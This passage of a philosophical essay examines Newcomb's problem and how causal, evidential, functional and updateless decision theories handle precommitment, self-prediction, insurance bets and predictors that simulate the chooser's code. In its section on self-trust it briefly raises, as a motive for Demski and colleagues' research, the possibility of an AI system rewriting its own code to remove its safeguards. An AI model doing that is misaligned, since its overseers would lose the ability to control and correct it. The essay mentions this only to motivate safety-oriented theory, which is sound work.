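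They also mention a less flattering explanation, that by not paying, the passenger would betray someone who saved her life. She has given her word and owes the driver something, whereas nobody owes the predictor anything. To use the case as support for one-boxing, we would have to remove the debt and the promise and see whether people still thought she should pay, which I would not assume.

Another difficulty for the subjunctive argument is that the chooser must imagine her procedure giving an output that it does not in fact give, and work out what else would then be different, including the contents of a box she can see. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for finding which things depend on a procedure's output. In this problem they can infer the dependence from the description of the predictor, but asserting that it exists will not persuade someone who thinks there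 is only a correlation.

### The chooser who finds the second box empty

Some arguments for one-boxing fail when the chooser can see that the box is empty. In the discussion of *"Fake Options" in Newcomb's Problem*, a forum post, one commenter objects to the reasoning that an always-correct predictor leaves only two real options: taking one box and getting a million, or taking both and getting a thousand. Someone looking at an empty box can see that taking it alone will not bring her a million. If she still follows the argument and takes only that box, she gets nothing.

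Gary Drescher's kind of argument does better under the usual rule. The predictor asked only what the chooser would do with a full box, so her response to an empty one doesn't affect the prediction, and she should take the thousand if she sees that the box is empty. FDT gives the same answer, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) builds it into its model of the problem. A follower of FDT is thus a conformist, and she disagrees with her opponents only about what to do with a full box.

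They stop agreeing if the predictor considers only what she would do on seeing the second box empty, and fills it if and only if it expects her to leave the thousand. At 99 per cent accuracy, a rebel, who takes both boxes when the second is full and leaves the thousand when it is empty, expects 0.99 × 1,001,000 = 990,990 dollars, while someone who always takes both expects 11,000. (These sums apply the reasoning of Yudkowsky and Soares to a rule they do not discuss.) By the subjunctive argument, a chooser who sees an empty box should therefore leave the 1,000 dollars and get nothing.

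Leaving the thousand beside an empty box is sensible if the chooser might be the simulation, since doing so may put a million in front of the real chooser. If she has proof that she is real, a follower of CDT takes the thousand. A follower of FDT still leaves it, although she knows that she is the one in a hundred for whom the predictor erred and that no one will receive a cent because of what she gives up. She can answer that the same policy made the other ninety-nine rich. This is much harder to accept than leaving 1,000 dollars beside a million, but the reasoning is the same. Anyone who accepts it when the box is full but rejects it when the box is empty needs a better reason than that the chooser with the full box goes home a millionaire.

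## An agent that decides before the prediction, or predicts its own later choice

Suppose a follower of CDT hears on Monday that a predictor will examine her on Tuesday and that she will face the boxes on Wednesday. Her actions on Monday can still affect her state of mind on Tuesday, and therefore the contents of the opaque box. If she makes sure she will take only the opaque box, she can expect R × 1,000,000 dollars. If she does nothing, she will take both boxes on Wednesday and can expect 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000 dollars. CDT therefore tells her on Monday to bind herself to taking one box, provided this costs less than the difference.

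*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) lets the agent buy this kind of precommitment. For 300,000 dollars, the agent can sign a contract that makes it pay 2,000 dollars if it takes both boxes. Two-boxing then gains 1,000 dollars and loses 2,000, so CDT recommends one-boxing whatever the opaque box holds. At R = 0.9, a follower of CDT who signs before the prediction expects 600,000 dollars after the fee, compared with 101,000 if she does not sign. Signing before the prediction is worthwhile whenever R is above 0.6505. After the prediction, she refuses to sign because the contract can no longer affect the box's contents. A follower of EDT never signs, because he expects to take one box anyway.

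It is odd for the follower of CDT to pay 300,000 dollars to change what she will choose on Wednesday, since she regards the choice she would otherwise make as rational. Someone who gives a friend her car keys before a party expects to judge badly later, but the follower of CDT expects to judge well by her own standards.

A program might be able to rewrite its own decision rule instead of paying for a contract. Suppose a program that follows CDT can do this on Monday and expects to meet two predictors, each right 99 per cent of the time. One copied its code on Sunday, and the other will copy it on Tuesday. If the new rule takes one box from the Tuesday predictor, the program expects 990,000 dollars from that game instead of 11,000. But taking one box from the Sunday predictor would give up 1,000 dollars for nothing, because the program can't change on Monday what was copied on Sunday. So it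 writes a rule that takes one box only if the predictor copied its code after the rewrite. The Sunday predictor can foresee this, so programs that rewrite themselves this way will average 11,000 dollars against it.

The new rule is no longer CDT, since it leaves 1,000 dollars beside a box that is already full or empty. It also treats two equally accurate predictors differently only because they made their predictions on different dates. A critic will call this arbitrary. A defender of CDT can answer that the date determines whether the rewrite could have affected the prediction, which is what matters in CDT. If the program thinks it might be the copy that the Sunday predictor is running, the argument from being simulated gives it a reason to take one box there too. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) side with the critic in *Understanding Trust*. They think a decision theory that recommends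 switching to another one is in some sense inconsistent, and they give CDT in Newcomb's problem as an example.

Some writers think the decision comes before the prediction even in the standard problem. As Neal reports, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds that deliberating at the boxes only reveals a view the chooser already had when the predictor examined her. Peter Slezak has suggested a predictor that reads a decision from brain signals about 0.4 seconds before the person is aware of it. If either is right about the timing, the decision could cause the prediction, and one-boxing would be consistent with CDT. Neal replies to Spohn that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. He thinks the half second in Slezak's proposal is absurdly short, since the problem requires the chooser to have plenty of time to think after the boxes have been filled.

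### Intending to do what one will have no reason to do

Without a contract, the chooser might try to make up her mind on Monday. Gregory Kavka's 1983 paper *The Toxin Puzzle* suggests this is harder than it sounds. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine can reliably detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning. You keep it even if you then change your mind. You may not arrange any extra incentive to drink, such as a bet with a friend.

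At midnight you can already see that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and that drinking will only make you ill. Kavka concluded that you could not form the intention to drink, because people intend to do things for reasons that count in favour of doing them, and the million is only a reason to have the intention. Beliefs are similar. If someone offered you a million dollars to believe that the moon is made of cheese, you would want to believe it but would have no more evidence for it.

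Newcomb's predictor is harder to satisfy than Kavka's billionaire, who pays for an intention even if you drop it before acting. If the predictor forecasts what the chooser will do on Wednesday, a resolution that she will abandon that day does not help her. A follower of CDT who knows herself well expects to follow CDT at the boxes too and take both, so she can hardly intend to take one.

A natural reply is that people often keep resolutions. If you would rather be ill for a day than feel the shame of breaking one, you have a reason to drink. But that shame changes the payoffs, just as the contract did, and Kavka's puzzle is about someone without such feelings. EDT gives her little help either, because if she clearly remembers what she intended at midnight, drinking gives her no further evidence about whether she has been paid. A more interesting reply is that having made the resolution is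 itself a reason to carry it out, even if breaking it would have no bad consequences. The philosopher David Gauthier defended a view of this kind.

### What accuracy is worth to each chooser

Being easy to predict raises the average return of an agent that takes one box, but lowers that of an agent that takes both.

| Accuracy (R) | One-boxers receive on average | Two-boxers receive on average | Difference |
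|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 600,000 dollars | 401,000 dollars | 199,000 dollars |
| 0.9 | 900,000 dollars | 101,000 dollars | 799,000 dollars |
| 1 | 1,000,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars | 999,000 dollars |

Each extra percentage point of accuracy gives one-boxers 10,000 dollars more on average and two-boxers 10,000 dollars less. A perfectly predictable two-boxer does worst of anyone in the table. If a two-boxer made herself harder to read before the examination, lowering the predictor's chance of being right about her from 0.9 to 0.6, she would gain 300,000 dollars on average. A one-boxer who did the same would lose 300,000 dollars. So if both could prepare for the examination, the one-boxer would try to become easier to predict and the two-boxer would try to become harder to predict.

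These figures also depend on the predictor being equally accurate about both groups. Neal notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi took high accuracy to mean only that the predictor is usually right overall, which is a much weaker condition. Suppose 990 people in 1,000 take both boxes, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for everyone. It is right 99 per cent of the time, but the ten one-boxers get nothing. Levi argued that the right choice is indeterminate if we know only the overall accuracy. Neal thinks it is natural to measure the predictor's accuracy separately for each choice, which avoids this problem.

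### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers point to the average returns and ask two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?" Both groups want money, and anyone can work out in advance that one-boxers will end up with more. If the choice with the better foreseeable return is the rational one, one-boxing is rational. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price make this argument for a predictor that is right 95 per cent of the time. Neal points out that it should apply equally at 51 per cent, where one-boxers average 510,000 dollars and two-boxers 491,000. Many people who find the argument persuasive at 95 per cent may be less comfortable with it at 51.

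David Lewis gave the best-known reply in a 1981 paper that takes the question as its title. He said two-boxers are not rich because they never had the chance to be. The million was not in the box when they chose, so if they had left the thousand they would have got nothing. The predictor had reserved the million for people it expected to choose irrationally. A two-boxer can also point out that a one-boxer who found the million would have had 1,000 dollars more if she had taken both boxes.

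Lewis's reply works if the question is what a particular person would have received if she had acted differently. It is consistent with the claim that being the sort of person who takes both boxes leads to getting less money. So the two sides may disagree about whether the predictor rewards the act, the disposition to perform it, or the procedure that produced the decision.

Suppose people sometimes slip. A committed one-boxer who accidentally picks up both boxes will usually leave with 1,001,000 dollars, and a committed two-boxer who forgets the transparent box will usually leave with nothing. So the predictor rewards people it expects to one-box, not the act of leaving the thousand, which costs 1,000 dollars whatever the prediction was. A good predictor will usually base its expectation on people's dispositions. Their decision procedure matters to the prediction only because it affects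 what they will do. Someone who takes one box because of EDT and someone who does it because she distrusts transparent boxes both get the million.

Demski and colleagues distinguish fair decision problems from unfair ones in a similar way. It is fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it can walk somewhere else, but not for being written in one programming language rather than another. By this standard, a predictor that models each chooser accurately is fair, since any procedure that leads to one-boxing earns the million. The predictor in the town of Norwegians and Italians is unfair because it fills the box according to descent.

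This is a problem for defenders of FDT, who often use the argument from riches against CDT. Neal points out that a predictor which only sorts people into groups does not run or model the chooser's procedure, so FDT may recommend taking both boxes. If it does, followers of FDT in the town will average 201,000 dollars while one-boxers average 800,000, and the argument from riches can be used against FDT too. If FDT recommends one box even here, the chooser has to imagine that a different output from her own procedure would also have changed what earlier participants did, since the predictor learned from them. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical". A defender of FDT could reply that the argument applies only to fair problems, but then being richer is no longer enough to show that a group chose better.

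Neal makes a related point about a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Sue are embezzlers, and each has arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. Each can secretly cancel that payment and pay herself $1,000 instead. If both cancel, they get $1,000 each, and if neither does, they get $1,000,000 each. But if people are paired at random from one population, those who cancel end up $1,000 richer on average than those who don't, because both are equally likely to have a partner who doesn't cancel. Those who don't cancel can end up richer on average if people are paired within groups that differ in how often their members cancel, but Alice can't choose her group, just as a participant in the impersonal version can't choose her city. A one-boxer can agree about Alice and still say that an individual prediction is different, because it depends on what the predictor finds in the chooser herself.

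### Rational dispositions and rational acts

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He was mainly concerned with people who keep agreements even when they could gain by breaking them. If others can tell to some degree what you are like, they will make agreements with you only if you are disposed to keep them, so you do better with that disposition. Gauthier concluded that keeping the agreement is also rational when the time comes. The same reasoning supports leaving the thousand, because the disposition to leave it makes the predictor fill the box.

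Derek Parfit denied that an act must be rational if it comes from a rational disposition. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described an armed robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill the man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that temporarily makes him completely irrational, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit held that it was rational to take the drug, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Lewis could say the same about a chooser who turns herself into a one-boxer on Monday.

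Gauthier could reply that the drugged man isn't following a plan, whereas the one-boxer understands what she is doing and why she decided to do it. But threats are a harder problem for him. It may be rational to have a disposition to retaliate against any attack, because having it will probably prevent attacks. If someone attacks anyway, retaliating may be a disaster for both sides, and it is hard to believe that the disposition makes retaliating rational.

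Gauthier later narrowed his view in his 1994 paper *Assure and Threaten*, arguing that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so still leaves you better off than you would have been without the plan. Retaliating after a failed threat does not pass this test, but drinking the toxin does, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

In Newcomb's problem, the revised test supports leaving the thousand if the chooser's plan to one-box has probably led the predictor to fill the opaque box. It rules this out if she can see that the box is empty, because the plan has failed and following it only makes her poorer. This gives a principled reason to treat the two cases differently. But a predictor that checks only what she would do with an empty box will foresee that she takes the thousand, and will leave the real box empty. Parfit can also ask why a comparison with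 a plan she never adopted should matter on Wednesday, when both of her actual options are still open. People might use Gauthier's test to justify keeping a resolution, but it does not show that someone who breaks one is mistaken about what will benefit her now.

### Whether she can predict her own choice

In all of this, the agent forms expectations about what she will do at the boxes. Levi argued that she cannot do this while she is still deliberating. He defended his slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction", in essays collected in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997). He denied that she could assign probabilities to the options she is now choosing between, but did not deny that she could assign them to what other people will do or to what she will do next year.

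One argument for this view uses bets. Philosophers often measure how probable someone thinks something is by what she would pay for a bet on it. Suppose we offer the chooser a ticket that pays 1 dollar if she takes both boxes. If she has decided to take both, she should be willing to pay almost a dollar for it. But if she is undecided, she can buy the ticket and then take both boxes to make sure it pays. Her price reflects what she will do once she has the ticket, and it is hard to see how it could measure a degree of belief she had before.

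Another argument is about what counts as an option. If an agent is certain that she will choose rationally, and knows that two-boxing is rational, she should give one-boxing a probability of zero, and it is then hard to see how one-boxing could still be an option for her. Everitt and colleagues face a version of this problem in their formal model. They require the agent to give every act a positive probability, because it could not work out what an act with zero probability would be evidence of.

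The philosopher Alan Hájek rejects Levi's thesis in his 2016 paper *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. A natural answer to the betting argument is that a belief can exist even if a bet measures it badly, just as a small drop of water has a temperature even if a thermometer warms it. People also seem able to predict their own choices while deliberating. Someone reading a menu may think it 90 per cent likely that she will order the fish, as she always does, and still consider the lamb. James Joyce, who defends CDT, adds that a free agent need not base her beliefs about her own acts on past evidence alone, because deciding to do something can make it reasonable to believe that she will do it. These replies seem to me to show that self-prediction is possible, though they also suggest that the probabilities may change quickly as the agent deliberates.

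The dispute matters to CDT because of how it uses probabilities. EDT asks how likely the box is to be full given each act, and it can do this without saying how likely the acts are. CDT uses a single probability that the predictor expected one-boxing, p. If the chooser trusts the predictor's accuracy, then

p = R × q + (1 − R) × (1 − q),

where q is her probability that she will take one box. If q has no value, p generally has none either. In the standard problem this does no harm, since two-boxing is better by 1,000 dollars at every p. It does matter if she also has to bet on the prediction.

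### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed describes such a game, called Newcomb insurance, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The opaque box now holds 100 dollars if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is always empty. After choosing, but before looking in the opaque box, the chooser must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins 25 dollars or loses 75, and a bet that it was wrong wins 75 or loses 25. Both bets are fair if R is 0.75. The table shows the chooser's total winnings for each plan and EDT's valuation for R = 0.8.

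| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Value under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet it was right | 125 dollars | −75 dollars | 85 dollars |
| One box, bet it was wrong | 75 dollars | 75 dollars | 75 dollars |
| Both boxes, bet it was right | 25 dollars | 25 dollars | 25 dollars |
| Both boxes, bet it was wrong | 175 dollars | −25 dollars | 15 dollars |

EDT recommends taking one box and betting that the prediction was right. But taking both boxes and betting that it was wrong pays 50 dollars more, whatever the prediction was. Similarly, taking one box and betting that the prediction was wrong always pays 50 dollars more than taking both and betting that it was right. A follower of CDT who chooses a whole plan at the start will therefore rule out both plans that bet on the predictor being right.

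She then has trouble choosing between the other two. Taking one box and betting that the prediction was wrong is worth 75 dollars for certain. Taking both boxes with the same bet is worth 200 × p − 25 dollars, so she should do that if p is above 1/2. At R = 0.8, p is 0.6 × q + 0.2. If she becomes sure that she will take one box, p rises to 0.8 and taking both is worth 135 dollars, so she should switch to both. Once she is sure of that, p falls to 0.2 and taking both is worth 15 dollars, so she should switch back, and neither plan is ratifiable. If Levi is right that q has no value, CDT cannot compare the two plans.

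The bet causes further trouble if she makes it as a separate decision. Once she has chosen, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the prediction was right, so betting that it was right is worth 5 dollars and betting that it was wrong loses 5. These values are the same under CDT and EDT. But at the start, CDT ruled out both plans that include betting that the prediction was right.

Ahmed considers a follower of CDT who foresees how she will bet and takes this into account when choosing her boxes. If she initially thinks the predictor probably expected one-boxing, she will take one box, and as she settles on this she becomes more confident that the predictor did expect it. If she initially thinks it probably expected two-boxing, she will likewise settle on taking both. Either way, another plan would have paid 50 dollars more whatever the prediction was. Two-boxers often tell one-boxers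 that they could have done better whatever was in the box, and Ahmed argues that the same objection applies to followers of CDT.

The argument counters that complaint but doesn't show that EDT is right, since the EDT plan is also 50 dollars worse than another. It shows that a sequence of choices, each best when it is made, can add up to a plan that is worse in every case than another. The follower of CDT would want to commit herself to betting that the prediction was wrong, but then she would again be unable to settle on how many boxes to take.

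Neal argues that nobody could actually run this game without simulating the participants. He imagines a display showing how many boxes the chooser is going to take, and a button that changes the number. Her choice becomes final at some point in the last ten minutes, but she does not know exactly when. If she chooses between whole plans as CDT prescribes, she presses the button whenever the other number looks better. In the end she switches back and forth, and the number on display at the crucial moment is as good as random. If the predictor cannot foresee her timing, the prediction is independent of her choice, and so

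R = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

She keeps switching because p stays close to 1/2, and when p is 1/2, R is also 1/2, whatever q is. But the game requires R to be above 0.75. Only a predictor that could simulate every distraction and every shift in her chair could predict when she would press the button.

This argument works for choosers who keep treating the boxes and the bet as one plan, but it does not clearly work for the chooser Ahmed describes, who foresees her bet and settles on a choice. A predictor might forecast that choice from what she thought when she first heard about the game. Neal doubts that a first impression should decide the matter after careful thought, but he does not prove from this that she could not settle. He also reports a different approach from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, who hold that a decision rule should not require people to maximise a quantity if, once they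 settle on the act that maximises it, they may no longer be able to know that it does.

Neal thinks CDT and EDT give the same advice if the predictor simulates the chooser almost perfectly. Suppose the chooser expects herself and her counterpart to take one box and bet that the prediction was right. The real chooser then gets 125 dollars. If she is real, switching to both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong gains 50 dollars. If she is simulated, switching makes the predictor expect two-boxing, and the real chooser gets −75 dollars, a loss of 200. At even odds, switching loses 75 dollars on average. Of the four plans, only the original is ratifiable.

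There can still be more than one stable equilibrium. If the transparent box holds 40 dollars, there is another in which she always bets that the prediction was wrong and takes one box with probability 0.65. Each act she might choose is then worth 99.50 dollars to her, and if she departs slightly from this mixture, she has a reason to return to it. Neal follows the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in choosing the equilibrium with the highest value, which is the plan worth 125 dollars. This is sensible, but it adds a further rule to CDT. Three simulations raised the same difficulty, because two-boxing was also ratifiable there. Neal wonders whether it is reasonable to imagine near-perfect simulation of such an unsettled chooser, since the smallest error might change what she does.

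### Evidence from the next act or from the whole policy

A follower of EDT also has to decide how to use expectations about later acts. Everitt and colleagues show that there are two natural ways to do this. In action-evidential decision theory, the agent treats only its next act as evidence about what it will observe next. In policy-evidential decision theory, it also treats everything it would do later as evidence. For an observation e, the two forms use the probabilities

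Action form: Pr(e | history, next act)

Policy form: Pr(e | history, next act, policy for all later acts).

They work out each later choice in the same way, so the agent does not plan to do something it would then refuse to do. In a problem with only one act, the two forms are identical.

The difference shows up when the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. Both forms advise against looking, for the same reason that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold. But they value the look differently. Suppose R is 0.9 and the agent starts out thinking it equally likely that the box is full or empty. (The following figures apply the definitions of Everitt and colleagues to this case.) In the action form, deciding to look is no evidence about the box, so looking is worth

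0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000 dollars.

In the policy form, the agent knows that it will take both boxes after it looks, and counts this as evidence that the box is empty. Looking is then worth

0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000 dollars.

Not looking is worth 900,000 dollars in both forms. If someone offered the agent 500,000 dollars to look, it would accept under the action form and refuse under the policy form. The action form leaves out something the agent knows about itself. If the predictor remains 90 per cent accurate about people who look, the policy form gives the better estimate, since those who look and then take both boxes will average 101,000 dollars from them.

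Using the whole policy as evidence can also lead to strange behaviour. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes people like cats and makes them ill. The agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Both forms of EDT refuse to pet the kitten, just as EDT seems to forbid smoking in the lesion case. The policy form also skips the doctor, because the agent takes its policy of not petting kittens as a sign that it is healthy. The action form goes to the doctor, because the agent has not yet refused to pet a kitten. CDT goes to the doctor and pets the kitten.

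Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent using the policy form cannot make rain seem unlikely by planning to do something very out of character if it rains. They say the agent would usually have no reason to carry out such a plan once it was raining, so it cannot adopt the plan now. This is the same obstacle as in Kavka's puzzle.

CDT has only one sequential form. It treats acts as outside interventions, so later acts provide no evidence about the next observation, and Everitt and colleagues prove that the probabilities are the same whether or not those acts are taken into account. A follower of CDT is therefore indifferent to looking into the box, since she will take both boxes whether or not she looks.

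### Trusting one's later self

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent trusts its later self, meaning that it would not prefer to modify that self if given the chance. This matters to them partly because an AI system that can change its own code might remove its safeguards. By their definition, the follower of CDT who pays for a contract on Monday does not trust herself to choose on Wednesday.

Their results concern updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent picks the act or policy that looks best from its prior, the probabilities it had before it made any observations. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, he gives you 100 dollars, but only if you would have paid after heads. An agent following CDT or EDT keeps its money once it knows that the coin landed heads.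 An updateless agent pays without needing a contract to force it, because a policy of paying is worth 45 dollars on average before the flip.

One version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, provided that the problem is fair, meaning that the agent's expected payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes a modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without one and so has the same expected payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would adopt a policy of one-boxing and save the 300,000 dollars.

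The proof is simple because the agent has already made every decision by the time the question of trust comes up. A more realistic agent would have to think again in each new situation. The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses one act at a time, still using its prior, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it presses green on the other occasion is less than one in three, it will press red, and may get $5 instead of $10.

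Under the second theorem, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself if the problem is fair and contains no coordination traps like this one. Demski and colleagues admit that this result is not very satisfying, because they have assumed most of what an agent would need to establish before it could trust itself. In their third theorem, the agent instead reasons about its later choice, knowing that it will follow the rule of UDT 1.0 but not necessarily which act it will choose. The theorem allows only modifications that change the agent's response to a single observation. It also keeps an assumption about coordination and requires the agent to value its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best act.

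That last requirement is strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They describe all these results as sketches. They use probabilities partly to avoid an obstacle for agents that must prove things about their own later acts. The theorems show only that modification is never strictly better, so an agent might still modify itself if doing so left it no worse off.

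Even with more realistic assumptions, a result of this kind would not settle the dispute between Gauthier and Parfit. It would show that an updateless agent on Monday has no reason to interfere with what it will do on Wednesday. Parfit could accept this and still say that on Wednesday, with the boxes already filled, the agent makes a mistake by leaving the thousand. To rule out his view, we would have to assume that a rational agent must never want to replace its own decision rule, which is what he and Gauthier disagree about.

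## A predictor that runs the chooser's program

Suppose the chooser is a deterministic computer program, which always gives the same output for the same input. Its input is a description of the two boxes, and its output is either "one box" or "both boxes". The predictor runs a copy of the program on the same description, reads the output, and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. The original program then runs. Neal points out that a program is far easier to copy than a person, because engineers design digital computers to allow it. If the program's surroundings are artificial too, with no camera on the outside world, the predictor can run the copy on a faster machine and have a perfect prediction before the original starts.

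Unless the hardware fails, the program can only leave with 1,000,000 dollars or 1,000. It could take both boxes and find the million, or take one and find nothing, only if the same code gave different outputs for the same input. The argument from a shared computation starts from this fact. When the program deliberates, it computes what its code returns for this description of the problem. The result is the same in both runs, so by settling on "one box" the program also settles what the predictor's copy returned.

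This argument works even if the copy is not conscious and the original is certain that it is the original. The program might be three lines long and return "one box" whenever the description contains the word "predictor". The predictor could then work out the answer by reading the code. Someone who relies on the shared computation can therefore ignore Neal's question of whether two computers running the same program would produce two conscious beings or one.

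A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) accepts that the predictor runs the chooser's program and still takes both boxes. The two runs have a common cause, the code, but the later run does not affect the earlier one. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking and cancer also have a common cause, a lesion, and nearly everyone thinks the agent should smoke. One-boxers therefore have to explain how the code differs from the lesion.

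### A node for the function

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the lesion case by what a follower of CDT would do beforehand. In its version of the lesion case, a gene makes its carriers prone to fatal throat abscesses and also more likely to chew gum, which gives slight protection against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. Among everyone else, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. So it is better to chew gum whether or not you have the gene, although chewing is a sign that you do. A follower of CDT will bind herself to one-boxing if she can do so before the prediction, but she has no reason to bind herself to avoid gum, because that wouldn't change her genes.

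This shows that the two problems differ even by CDT's standards, but not that the difference still matters once the chooser faces the boxes, when it is too late to make a resolution the predictor will detect.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) represents the difference in the agent's model of the world. Causal decision theorists often draw such a model as a diagram, with a node for each event and arrows from causes to effects. TDT adds nodes for the outputs of computations. For example, someone who knows exactly how two calculators work, but has not done the sum they are working on, expects their displays to agree, and TDT represents this with a node for the sum's answer. TDT also includes a node for the agent's own decision, which it treats as the output of a computation.

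FDT, which grew out of TDT, has the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function if both compute it. They treat ordinary causal dependence as a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down a calculator's display, what she writes depends on the display. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, and choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

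To compare acts, they borrow an operation called *do* from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets one node of the diagram to a chosen value, recalculates everything that the arrows lead to from there, and leaves the rest alone. CDT applies it to the node for the agent's physical act:

CDT: choose the act a that maximises E[V | do(Act = a), Observation = x]

FDT: choose the act a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

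Here V is the value of the outcome and E its expected value. P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for the diagram and x for what the agent has observed. Inside the brackets, FDT(P, G, x) is a node in the agent's model that represents the output of the calculation the agent is carrying out. This is circular but harmless, because the agent can name the output before it knows what the output is. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to write programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

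In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the function to the act, and another runs from the function to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the box and the act together determine the payoff. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, the agent first sets the function's output to "one box". Its act becomes one-boxing, and the chance of a full box becomes 0.99. It then sets the output to "both boxes", and the chance of a full box falls to 0.01. The two values are

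One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 dollars

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars.

With exact copies and no errors, the expected payoffs are 1,000,000 dollars for one-boxing and 1,000 dollars for two-boxing. EDT gives the same figures, but by treating the act as evidence, so the two theories can disagree in other problems. The table shows what varies with the act under each theory, assuming that the follower of EDT does not use the tickle defence.

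| | Chance that the box is full | Chance that Susan has the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 if one box, 0.01 if both | Higher if she smokes |
| CDT | The same for both acts | The same for both acts |
| FDT | 0.99 if one box, 0.01 if both | The same for both acts |

FDT therefore recommends both one-boxing and smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on the second result. They think the lesion case is badly confused, because nobody would smoke in a population that followed EDT, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. They prefer an example where the tickle defence doesn't help.

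An agent has heard a rumour that termites have done a million dollars' worth of damage to her house. A predictor who is always right and always honest finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for 1,000 dollars if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. She receives the letter. Under EDT she pays, because given the letter, paying is proof that her house is sound. But agents who pay have termites just as often as agents who refuse. If the chance of termites is t, being an agent who pays costs 1,000 × (1 − t) dollars on average, since payers get the letter whenever their house is sound. Under CDT and FDT she refuses. In the FDT diagram, the output of her function affects whether she receives the letter but not whether she has termites.

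### Can she keep the prediction fixed?

One objection is that an agent who follows FDT can work out that it will take one box, and so be 99 per cent sure that the box is full, in which case it might seem sensible to take the extra 1,000 dollars too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that to consider taking both boxes, the agent must suppose that its function returns "both boxes", and that on this supposition the box is probably empty, however confident the agent is that it will take only one.

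They answer the dominance argument in the same way. To say that two-boxing is better whatever the prediction was, we have to imagine changing the act while keeping the prediction fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048, while the sum is still 7336. They argue that every theory has its own way of supposing that the agent acts differently, and so its own notion of dominance. An appeal to dominance therefore cannot settle which theory is right.

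The dominance argument does rely on CDT's way of supposing things, but this way has the advantage of supposing events that could happen, however unlikely. A calculator can show the wrong sum if a cosmic ray hits its circuits, and a robot arm can pick up both boxes even though its program returned "one box". But the program's code, run correctly on the same input, could not return anything other than what it does return.

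### Supposing that a fixed function returns something else

If the program's code returns "one box", then to evaluate two-boxing, FDT requires the program to suppose that the same code returns "both boxes" for the same input. This is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 3159, and it is unclear what else would be true if it happened.

Barnett's Oxford philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, turns this into an argument against FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares give no strict definition of subjunctive dependence, so Barnett reconstructs one. On this definition, B depends on A in any of three cases: A causes B, A states the output of the agent's function and B follows logically from it, or A states that output and B is the agent's resulting behaviour. The second case causes trouble because, in classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction.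 The false statement that the code returns "both boxes" implies that the program receives 1,000 dollars, but also that it receives a billion. FDT could then recommend taking both boxes, or anything else.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by having the agent read the consequences off the diagram, which shows what changes with the function's output, instead of deriving them from a false statement. They would have preferred an operation that lets an agent suppose any mathematical claim to be true and see what follows, but they do not know how to define one, so they assume that someone has supplied the diagram. Pearl worked out how to discover causal diagrams from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a similar method for functions perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

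It is hard to say what else would be different if the program returned a different answer. Suppose it reaches "one box" by working out that 990,000 is greater than 11,000. For it to return "both boxes", something earlier would have to be different. Perhaps 990,000 would not be greater than 11,000, but that would also affect every bank and every other calculator. Perhaps the code would contain a different line, but the predictor copied the code before that edit, so the prediction might not change. FDT requires a supposition between these two, in which every run of this code returns something else and the rest of arithmetic stays the same. The diagram includes this supposition by stipulation, which doesn't show why it is the right one.

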